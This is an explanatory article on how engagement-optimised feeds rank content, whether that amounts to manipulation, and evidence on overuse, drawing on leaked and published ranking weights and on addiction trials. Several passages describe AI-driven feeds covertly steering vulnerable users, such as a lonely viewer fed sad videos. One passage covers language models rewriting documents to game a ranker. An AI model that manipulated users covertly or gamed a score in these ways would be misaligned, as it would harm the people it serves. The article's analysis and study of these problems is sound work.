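# Targeted manipulation by AI-optimised content: engagement-maximising stimuli and the legal protection of attention

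## What engagement optimisation is and when it counts as manipulation

Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing or creating content to raise engagement, as measured by clicks, watch time, replies, shares and return visits. Social media feeds, video apps, advertising systems and chatbots all use some form of it, mostly through machine learning, in which software finds patterns in records of past behaviour and uses them to predict what a person will do next. Much of this is useful, since nobody could sort through millions of videos by hand. The problem starts when the software finds ways of keeping people engaged that they would object to if they understood them. Critics then accuse services of addictive design or manipulation, though a service can be guilty of one without the other.

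### Why services compete for attention

Most feeds are free to use because advertisers pay for them. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $60.8 billion for April to June 2026, of which $59.4 billion came from advertising. It showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. The longer people stay on a feed, the more ads it can show them, and better recommendations can keep them there longer. Time spent on Facebook rose 5% in the third quarter of 2025, which PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* attributes to improvements in the recommendation software.

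People's attention does not grow with the supply of content. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) traces the line "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" to a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon. A viewer has the same few hours in an evening however many videos people upload, and every service funded by advertising competes for those hours.

### How a service finds out what holds people

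A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting that user's engagement. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes the two traditional methods. Collaborative filtering uses a table of users and items to find people whose past behaviour resembles the user's, and suggests what they liked. Content-based filtering uses features of the item and the person, such as a film's genre or a viewer's age. Newer systems train a model on past clicks to estimate how likely a person is to click on each item, then sort the items by that probability. Large feeds combine several such predictions into one score.

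Engineers define engagement fairly narrowly. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define it as an action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or spending time looking at it. They count return visits separately, as retention. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement more broadly, as behaviours that arise in normal use and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition can include return visits.

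The word "think" matters in that definition. A person may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch a video out of temptation. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use such cases to argue that engagement is only some evidence of value. Even so, most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, as Cunningham and colleagues document.

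Besides prediction, engagement optimisation relies on A/B tests, randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on different groups of users. For example, a team that wants to change how a feed treats long videos gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one, and compares what the groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks and track metrics such as clicks, the number of items shown and measures of quality.

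Two weeks is a short test, and a longer one can give the opposite result. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. A team judging by watch time at two weeks would probably have dropped the idea.

More important for the question of manipulation, a team can use A/B tests to find which version kept people engaged longer, then release that version without learning why it worked.

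### Addictive design and dark patterns

Addictive design means features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. The features usually listed, as in South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026), are infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Infinite scroll keeps loading more posts as the reader nears the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Push notifications prompt people to return to the app when they are doing something else. Many apps add streaks, which count consecutive days of use and reset to zero after a missed day.

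*How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the European think tank CFG, explains why such features might work. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the natural stopping points at which a person would otherwise decide whether to go on. Notifications that arrive at irregular intervals and feeds where something good turns up unpredictably resemble a slot machine, and behavioural research has found that unpredictable rewards are especially good at reinforcing a behaviour. That research concerns reward schedules in general, though, and only experiments on autoplay can show how much it adds to viewing.

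A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into a particular choice they would not otherwise make, such as buying something or agreeing to a consent form. The standard example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Addictive design increases how long and how often people use a service, and it may do so without deceiving anyone. When autoplay is on, users can see that the next video is starting. One product can use both, for instance if a company hides the autoplay switch four menus deep. European legislators now treat the two separately. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, prohibits dark patterns and regulates addictive features.

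### Heavy use, habit, compulsion and addiction

People call an app "addictive" to mean several different things. One is heavy use, which only means spending a lot of time on the app. A retired man who watches chess videos for four hours a day and is glad of it is a heavy user, but not an addict. Another is habit, a behaviour that a cue triggers with little thought, such as reaching for the phone whenever the lift is slow. Many habits are harmless, and some are welcome.

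Use becomes compulsive when a person continues against what they want on reflection, typically after trying and failing to cut down. Clinical addiction is a diagnosis that requires the loss of control to persist and do real damage to the person's life. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder along these lines, but has no equivalent for social media.

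The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bases its case against the European proposal on the objection that social media addiction "is not a recognized disorder" (ITIF, 2026). It argues that the Commission has confused addiction with attention and engagement. If features are addictive because they lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, ITIF argues, the same might be true of books and television.

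The point about diagnosis is right, and it is a good reason to keep clinical language out of claims about feeds. But it doesn't fully support ITIF's argument. A person can fail to stop, in the ordinary sense, without being ill, and researchers can look for this by asking people what they want and comparing their answers with what they do. "Excessive" is the harder of the two words to defend because it requires a standard, and usage logs don't contain one: the chess enthusiast's log would look the same as that of someone who hated every hour of play.

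### When influence becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making, often covertly. Philosophers disagree about how central covertness is to manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that interferes with how a person decides, and contrasts it with persuasion and coercion, which are both open. Persuasion offers someone reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though the victim still understands what is happening.

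They test the idea on a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting the drinker, who knows it. Other friends, aware that the drinker worries about gaining weight, quietly post articles on the calories in alcohol where the drinker is sure to see them. On this account, these friends are manipulating the drinker, even though the result is the better decision. The cases differ in whether the drinker could see the influence and take it into account.

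A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines influence as covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was moving them. Manipulation usually works by exploiting a vulnerability, such as a cognitive bias or a low mood, but strictly it requires only that the influence be intentionally hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still takes this view, defining manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

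Critics reply that some manipulation happens in plain sight. One of their examples is an employee who openly tempts his co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that the victim either cannot resist, and so is coerced, or can resist and has merely acted on bad reasons. This answer is neat but strained, because most people would say that the colleague exploited a weakness, and would not much care that he did it openly. The dispute matters for feeds because nearly everyone knows in a general way that apps are built to hold their attention. Susser and colleagues can fairly respond that knowing that something influences you is different from knowing how it does so. But then whether a feed counts as manipulative depends largely on how much a user has to know for its influence to count as open.

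In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus on the AI system so that their description of manipulation can apply even when no designer intended harm. They propose four axes rather than a single definition.

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people raises the reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase.
- **Intent:** whether the system's behaviour looks like the product of planning towards an objective, as opposed to chance. They stress that this implies nothing about a mind and excuses no engineer.
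- **Covertness:** the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one proposal that they discuss, whether the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

### A lonely viewer

A woman who lives alone might open a video app most evenings. At first, the feed shows her a mix of videos. She tends to stay longer after sad ones, as do other viewers with similar histories, so the model's estimates of how long sad videos will keep her watching go up. The feed then shows her more of them, and she stays even longer. The software has no variable for loneliness, no engineer wrote a rule about sadness, and no one at the company knows this is happening.

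The case is invented, but similar things have happened. CFG reports that engagement-optimised feeds show users with depression or anxiety more and more negative content, sometimes within minutes. It cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who encountered more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide in her last six months, some of which platforms had recommended without her looking for them. One inquest cannot show how common this pattern is, but it does show that the pattern can occur without anyone intending harm.

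On Susser and colleagues' account, the feed exploits a vulnerability in a way the viewer cannot readily see, but this is not strictly manipulation because nobody intends to hide it. They also have a looser category, the "manipulative practice", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. But if manipulation requires intent, it is hard to see how anyone could expect it from a strategy when nobody intends to hide what it does. A leaked Facebook document from 2017 described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". Susser and colleagues call that practice manipulative "beyond any doubt", and the only question they leave open is whether Facebook engaged in it, which the company denied. The teenagers' vulnerability is much like the lonely viewer's, but in their case someone had written down how to target it.

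The four axes give a less clear answer. The incentive exists, but it comes from the system as a whole rather than any one part. A model that predicts watch time is rewarded for accuracy. The push towards sad videos comes from sorting videos by those predictions and from A/B tests that keep whatever raises watch time.

Whether the feed intends to manipulate this woman is arguable, since it has no plan for her. But Carroll and colleagues mention a practical test, which is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If lonely viewers began to stay longer after comedies, the retrained feed would switch to comedies, so by that test the sad videos are no accident. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom they also cite, sets a lower standard for human manipulators, who need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. That standard seems to fit the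 company best, because it chose watch time as the aim and did not look at how the feed was increasing it.

Covertness is high, since not even the staff know. Harm is the hardest to settle. The videos may make her evenings worse, or they may console her. Whether the feed harmed her also depends on what it is compared with, which could be a feed in order of posting, a rival's feed or no app at all. Carroll and colleagues point out that each choice of baseline involves an unstated judgement about how people ought to be. Research on averages does not help much with her case either. CFG reports that studies find a small and uneven association between social media use and depressive symptoms in adolescents, and argues that an average can conceal serious harm to a few. That is true, but the harm to those few still needs separate evidence.

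Whether the feed manipulates her therefore depends on whether the definition requires a person with a purpose. Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether to ban only techniques that someone uses on purpose. For software that learns from behaviour, the broader definition, which doesn't require a purpose, is more useful, because a test of human purpose misses the cases this software is most likely to produce. But much ordinary entertainment also plays on moods, so the broader definition needs a further test, of harm or of endorsed preference, to avoid covering things like sad films.

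The case also illustrates targeted influence, which is fitted to the person. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way, whereas the feed is tailored to what works on this viewer and may show a neighbour something else. Susser and colleagues do not treat targeting as necessary for manipulation, but they think it makes manipulation worse because an influence shaped to one person's weak points is harder for that person to resist. Targeted influence is also harder for others to detect. As Carroll and colleagues note, a company that personalises everything may produce more versions of its product than it can monitor, and an inspector who opens the same app will see a different feed.

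## How a feed scores and ranks content

Software builds a personalised feed for each person when they open the app. The most detailed public example is X, formerly Twitter, which in August 2026 published the code for its "For You" feed together with the numbers that set the feed's priorities. Other large feeds follow broadly the same steps.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Scoring every post on a service for every viewer would take far too much computing, so the system begins with a rough selection of candidates. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates in the notes that accompany its code. The first supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. The second searches the rest of the platform by representing each viewer and each post as a list of numbers and retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted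 reading of the August code, the two sources together yield a few thousand posts.

A larger model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. It estimates how likely the viewer is to like, reply to, repost or report the post, copy its link, or follow or mute its author, and how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at it. None of these predictions is about the post's quality. The system combines them into a single score and sorts the posts by it.

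The system adjusts the sorted list before anyone sees it. A prolific author could fill the screen, so on X the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The system also spreads out similar posts, and it can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place so that newcomers get some audience. Fifty posts remain after these steps. Separate filters remove spam and content that breaks the rules, and the viewer gets thirty-five posts.

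The app then logs what the viewer does. If the model gave a post a 3% chance of a reply, the log records whether a reply came, and engineers retrain the model on millions of such records. In an analysis of Twitter's earlier code, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that these records matter much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. The records cover only posts that the feed showed, so if the model underrates some kind of post early on, there is little evidence to correct the mistake.

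### The score

Most ranking formulas that have become public are versions of this one:

score = sum over behaviours of (weight × predicted probability) + (weight of time × predicted watch time)

Machine learning predicts the probabilities and the watch time. Someone at the company sets the weights by hand in a settings file, perhaps after many tests.

Suppose a feed is choosing between two videos for one viewer. The first explains how to fix a bicycle brake, and the second is a rant about tipping in restaurants. A like has a weight of 1, and each second of watching has a weight of 0.01. All the figures here are invented.

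| | Bicycle brake | Tipping rant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Predicted watch time | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Score if a reply has weight 2 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Score if a reply has weight 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

With a reply weight of 2, the brake video scores 0.10 for likes, 0.02 for replies and 0.40 for time, and ranks well above the rant. At a weight of 10, the rant scores 0.50 from replies alone and ranks first. The order flips at a weight of 5.25. The company has changed only the value it assigns to a reply, while the viewer, the videos and the model's predictions have stayed the same.

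### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook began to rank posts in its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show a second motive. Drawing on these documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

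Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points Facebook gave each type of interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Around five different words were enough to make a comment significant. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger still earned 9 points.

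Staff settled on these point values in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The points therefore combined two different measures, what users valued and what got them to post again, under the name "meaningful".

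By Facebook's own measures, the change worked for a while. Daily use improved and the fall in comments slowed. The two accounts disagree about time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that it declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would, while a 2019 research note that Metz read lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. A team of its data scientists later wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

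The best-known detail of the leak is the angry emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, argued that the extra points pushed provocative content into people's feeds. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given the same five points to every new reaction, including "love" and "haha". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The critics are right that Facebook didn't single out anger, but the total number of "love" reactions is weak evidence of which posts rose. Comments were probably a bigger part of the problem than the emoji, because a post that starts a quarrel collects comments, and each could earn 30 points. Facebook cut "angry" to 1.5 points and in 2020 announced internally that it would cut it to zero.

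### TikTok's formula and Twitter's weights

TikTok's formula leaked without its numbers. In December 2021 the *New York Times* described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical colleagues. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* quotes the newspaper's statement that a company spokeswoman confirmed it as authentic. The formula has four terms:

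P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P and E are apparently the predictions, and V is the value the company assigns to each behaviour. Gizmodo reports that the engineers called the equation "highly simplified". Julian McAuley, a computer scientist quoted in FlowingData (2021), called it "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He thought TikTok's advantage came from its volume of data and from users willing to watch whatever it recommended.

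The company's "ultimate goal" in the same document is to grow the number of daily users through retention and time spent, as quoted in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021). The formula doesn't include retention, so whoever sets its values has to find the mix of likes, comments and playtime that brings people back the next day. A/B tests are the obvious way to find it.

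Twitter published actual ranking weights in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Social Media Today lists a weight of 13.5 for a predicted reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and 10 for opening a conversation and staying in it for two minutes. New York University's CSMaP, a centre that studies social media and politics, noted that the release left out the trained model and the data, so outsiders could see how much Twitter valued a reply but not which posts its model predicted would get one.

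### How X ranks posts in 2026

Those numbers went out of date in January 2026, when X released a new system built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. PPC Land traces the transformer to Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. X's system reads a sequence of the viewer's past actions, such as a like, a reply or a long look at a photograph, and predicts what the viewer will do with a given post, much as a chatbot's transformer reads a sequence of words and predicts the next one.

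Engineers used to choose the inputs to a feed's scoring model, such as how often a viewer had liked a certain author's posts that month. In a statement that LexisNexis quotes, xAI said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Its network now learns patterns from the viewer's history instead.

Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers X's published code less transparent than it first appears. He points out that earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that compared Republican with Democratic posts. A similar bias could now be in the trained network, where reading the code would not reveal it.

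X's August release of its ranking algorithm included the weights, which the January release had lacked. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, according to Social Media Today. A reply, a quote or a share by direct message has about 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Some predictions have negative weights: −31 for a block, −43 for a tap on "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

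*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of a single viewer's actions, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as readers soon concluded from the weights. The weights also compensate for rarity. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link copy adds 0.020, even though the link copy's weight is forty times as large. The same caution applies to Twitter's old weights, which commentators often read as fixed values for each action.

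X keeps adjusting its weights. It gives replies four times their normal weight on original posts between people who follow each other, similar to what Facebook attempted in 2018. Mick, who has followed the releases, counts four increases in the penalty for "not interested" since August in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from 43.2 to 55.72 in early December. Outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly what it publishes. Still, Musk said in January that no other social media company does this, and Facebook's weights and TikTok's formula became public only through leaks.

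### What creators do about the score

People who depend on a feed for their audience soon learn which posts it promotes. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts spread the most. One BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works".

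Hagey and Horwitz found all of this in Facebook's internal papers, but it is testimony from people with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed had lost traffic to the change, and a political party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame an algorithm. Facebook's own analysis gives the testimony some support. In November 2018 a researcher at the company found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of many other popular publishers. This is only a correlation, but a publisher watching its own traffic figures would see it too and could act on it.

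Creators can adapt to the formula without knowing it. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research describing some who make clickbait or conspiracy videos because they believe that algorithms favour controversy. Others ask their viewers to reply.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what happens when all creators compete for engagement. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many gaming tricks, such as a misleading headline, to put into it. Users like quality and dislike tricks. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks raise it more for the same cost. The platform shows each user the most engaging item the user would still be willing to consume, and creators earn a fixed amount for being shown, minus their costs.

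An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Let the user's benefit from an item be 1 + quality − tricks, and let the user leave if it falls below zero. Tricks take almost no effort to add. A creator whose item has a quality of 2 can add up to 3 units of tricks without losing the user, and one whose item has a quality of 5 can add up to 6. Both add as many as they can, because tricks raise the score. The better item therefore has more tricks, and the user's benefit from either item is zero. If the platform picked items at random instead, neither tricks nor quality would help a creator, so creators would add neither and the user's benefit would be 1.

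The paper proves both results in a more general form, showing that quality and gaming rise together and that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, though the paper acknowledges that platforms cannot always observe quality. Surprisingly, the average quality of what people consume can fall when tricks become more expensive. Competition drives creators to spend up to what an audience is worth to them, so when tricks cost more, less money is left for quality.

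These theorems show what can happen under the model's assumptions. Immorlica and colleagues tested one of the theorems against Twitter data and found that quality and gaming rose together. The model assumes that users can tell how good an item is before they open it. This assumption fits clickbait poorly, since misleading headlines work because real people can't tell.

Software can also adapt to a score. *CHASE* (2026) simulated this using language models, with no human creators, real feed or real audience. One model ranked documents, a second rewrote them over 20 rounds to climb the ranking, and a third judged their quality. Although the ranking model stayed fixed, the relationship between a document's rank and its quality changed as the documents were rewritten.

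### How platforms temper the score

No large feed ranks posts by the raw score alone. Some corrections are part of the formula itself, such as X's penalties for posts that a viewer is likely to mute or report. These corrections depend on people making the effort to complain, and someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may never have tapped "not interested".

Surveys can detect some of that regret. X's code includes a slot for one at the twelfth position in the feed. A platform can train a model on the answers, predict how each viewer would rate each post, and add that prediction to the post's score with its own weight. But few people answer surveys, so such a model has far less training data than one that predicts clicks.

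Other corrections lower the scores of particular content. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and says its ranking ignores predicted replies to them. Mick found the labels in the December code but could not confirm that the final setting needed to apply them was on. If it is, asking for replies will no longer raise a post's score, at least until creators find wording that the classifier misses.

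Integrity filters work separately from the score, so they can remove a post or hide it behind a warning however engaging it is. On X, 26 of these checks apply only if the viewer doesn't follow the author. The reasoning is that a spam filter set to catch nearly everything will also catch innocent posts, and that hiding a stranger's post by mistake does less damage than hiding one from somebody the viewer chose to follow.

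Facebook's experience shows how hard it can be to withdraw an effective ranking weight. Its 2018 formula included a prediction called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in someone's feed if people further down the reshare chain were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests on political and health content, reducing that term also reduced the spread of false posts. These tests are stronger evidence than the complaints from publishers and political parties because Facebook changed the ranking and observed the effect. In spring 2020, it made the change for those two categories.

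Facebook staff wanted to go further and proposed internally that the company drop the term for all content. They pointed out that the software for recognising political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence, so a fix limited to political posts did least in the countries that most needed it. According to an account that one of the team leaders wrote after briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, he was open to a test but not to a launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests of a feed that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

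## Whether people use feeds more than they want to

Ranking posts by predicted behaviour makes sense if behaviour shows what people want, so that someone who watches forty short videos in a row wanted to watch about forty. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. However, in a survey of 1,933 American adults reported in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), more than half felt they used their smartphones too much. About 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

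Complaints like these are easy to make, though, and need not mean much. Saying that you spend too long on your phone is a bit like saying that you ought to read more. Researchers have therefore looked for stronger evidence, such as whether people will pay for a tool that locks them out of an app, and how they feel after weeks without the app.

### An impulsive and a reflective user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A well-meaning host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it either way. In their model, the people running the platform also aim to make users happy, but they go wrong because they can observe only how much users consume.

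The user in the model has two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective: it looks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. After each item there is a chance that system 1 carries on to the next one without any decision. System 2 can leave only when that doesn't happen. The model needs four quantities:

- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that system 1 carries on after an item.
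- q, its span, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.

A visit has two phases. At first system 2 is still interested, and this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, each with a net value of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may keep going. That phase lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives the expected number of items, E[T], and the expected net benefit by system 2's standards, E[S]:

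E[T] = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If E[S] would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both are zero.

Suppose a redesign raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected run, counted from the last item the user wanted, grows from 1/(1−0.5) = 2 items to 1/(1−0.9) = 10. The user wanted only the first item of each run, so the expected number of unwanted items rises from 1 to 9. These figures do not depend on v̄, the value of the content.

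The next table uses the invented values v̄ = 3 and W = 1 to compare that redesign with one that keeps the content interesting for longer.

| | Original feed | More moreish | Longer interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.923 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Total items, E[T] | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Net benefit, E[S] | 9 | 1 | 25 |

An A/B test that measures session length would find the same increase, from 6 items to 14, for both redesigns, even though the moreish version nearly wipes out the user's benefit and the other almost triples it. If the team raises p above about 0.91 in the moreish version, the net benefit turns negative and the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it would explain why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among a platform's heaviest users.

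Engagement and benefit can diverge even without temptation. A long series of instructional videos holds people longer than one short video that answers the question, even if system 1 is never involved. Moreishness also isn't always bad, since tempting content may be more enjoyable too, and then some of it leaves the user better off. A company could find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. However, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

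The model is theoretical and includes no data on how large p is for any real feed. It also always treats system 2's preferences as the ones that count, though a person's plans aren't always wiser than their impulses. Someone who meant to read about pensions may have been better off watching a comedian instead. Finally, the model assumes that yesterday's scrolling has no effect on today's, so explaining why people open the app again requires an account of habit.

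### Habit and the slot machine

Habits depend on cues, and Anderson and Wood (2021) found evidence of this in a 2008 Facebook redesign. The new layout impeded posting only among frequent, habitual users. If those users had been making a fresh decision each time, their experience should have helped them adapt. It seems that they had been posting more or less automatically and that the redesign removed the cues they relied on.

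The popular comparison of feeds with slot machines concerns a different mechanism, intermittent reward. A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. One explanation of why this keeps people playing is that people and animals learn from prediction errors, the differences between the reward they expected and the one they got. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* explains that the error shrinks to nothing as they learn if the reward is certain, but never disappears if it is uncertain, so the dopamine response that drives motivation can persist. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* describes animal experiments in which unpredictable rewards later led to riskier choices than rewards on a fixed schedule did.

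But the reward schedule that keeps gamblers playing may be poor at building habits. According to *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, habits develop faster on interval schedules, where a reward becomes available after some time has passed, than on ratio schedules, where it depends on the number of actions. Unpredictable wins may even slow habit formation, because they keep people paying attention. The paper suggests that gambling can still become compulsive because the excitement, or the escape from distress, comes quite predictably with every bet.

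A feed seems to involve both schedules. Each swipe might bring up something good, which resembles a ratio schedule. Replies to a post accumulate over time no matter how often its author checks, which is closer to an interval schedule. If the gambling research applies to feeds, checking for replies should become a habit more readily than scrolling.

It is uncertain whether the comparison with gambling carries over to feeds. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, only that social feedback is variable and intermittent. The ranking formulas that have become public don't hold back good posts to make the feed unpredictable. Much of the unpredictability probably arises because the algorithms' predictions are often wrong. So the comparison describes what scrolling can feel like, but it is weak evidence that anyone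 has set a feed's rewards as a casino sets its payouts.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists define addiction by two measurable features: habit formation, meaning that use today increases use later, and a self-control problem, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for both in a randomised trial reported in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Each participant installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

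To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. They also knew about the payments three weeks ahead, so they could have made the later reduction easier by cutting down early, but few seem to have done so.

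To measure self-control, the researchers let a separate, randomly chosen group of participants set daily limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. This is better evidence than a complaint in a survey, because a person with perfect self-control has no reason to pay for limits on their own use.

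The trial's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from a model fitted to these results. The limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day. Because less use today also leads to less use later, the model predicts that permanently removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds, though most of the alternatives that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a larger effect. The effect also varied widely between people, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%.

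The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the pandemic had just begun. Short videos have since become far more common. The surveys also helped people set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and the researchers expect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. The trial counted web browsers as "social media", so some of that time probably went on shopping or looking up train times. Most importantly, the trial did not change the feeds themselves, so it measured overuse of the apps but not how much of it the ranking caused. People might also overuse a feed that showed posts in chronological order.

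People can overuse an app and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform, beyond anything they pay for it, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues also distinguish addictive features, which users would choose in advance to do without, from features that are simply engaging. Both kinds increase time spent, and the researchers call for more work on how to tell them apart.

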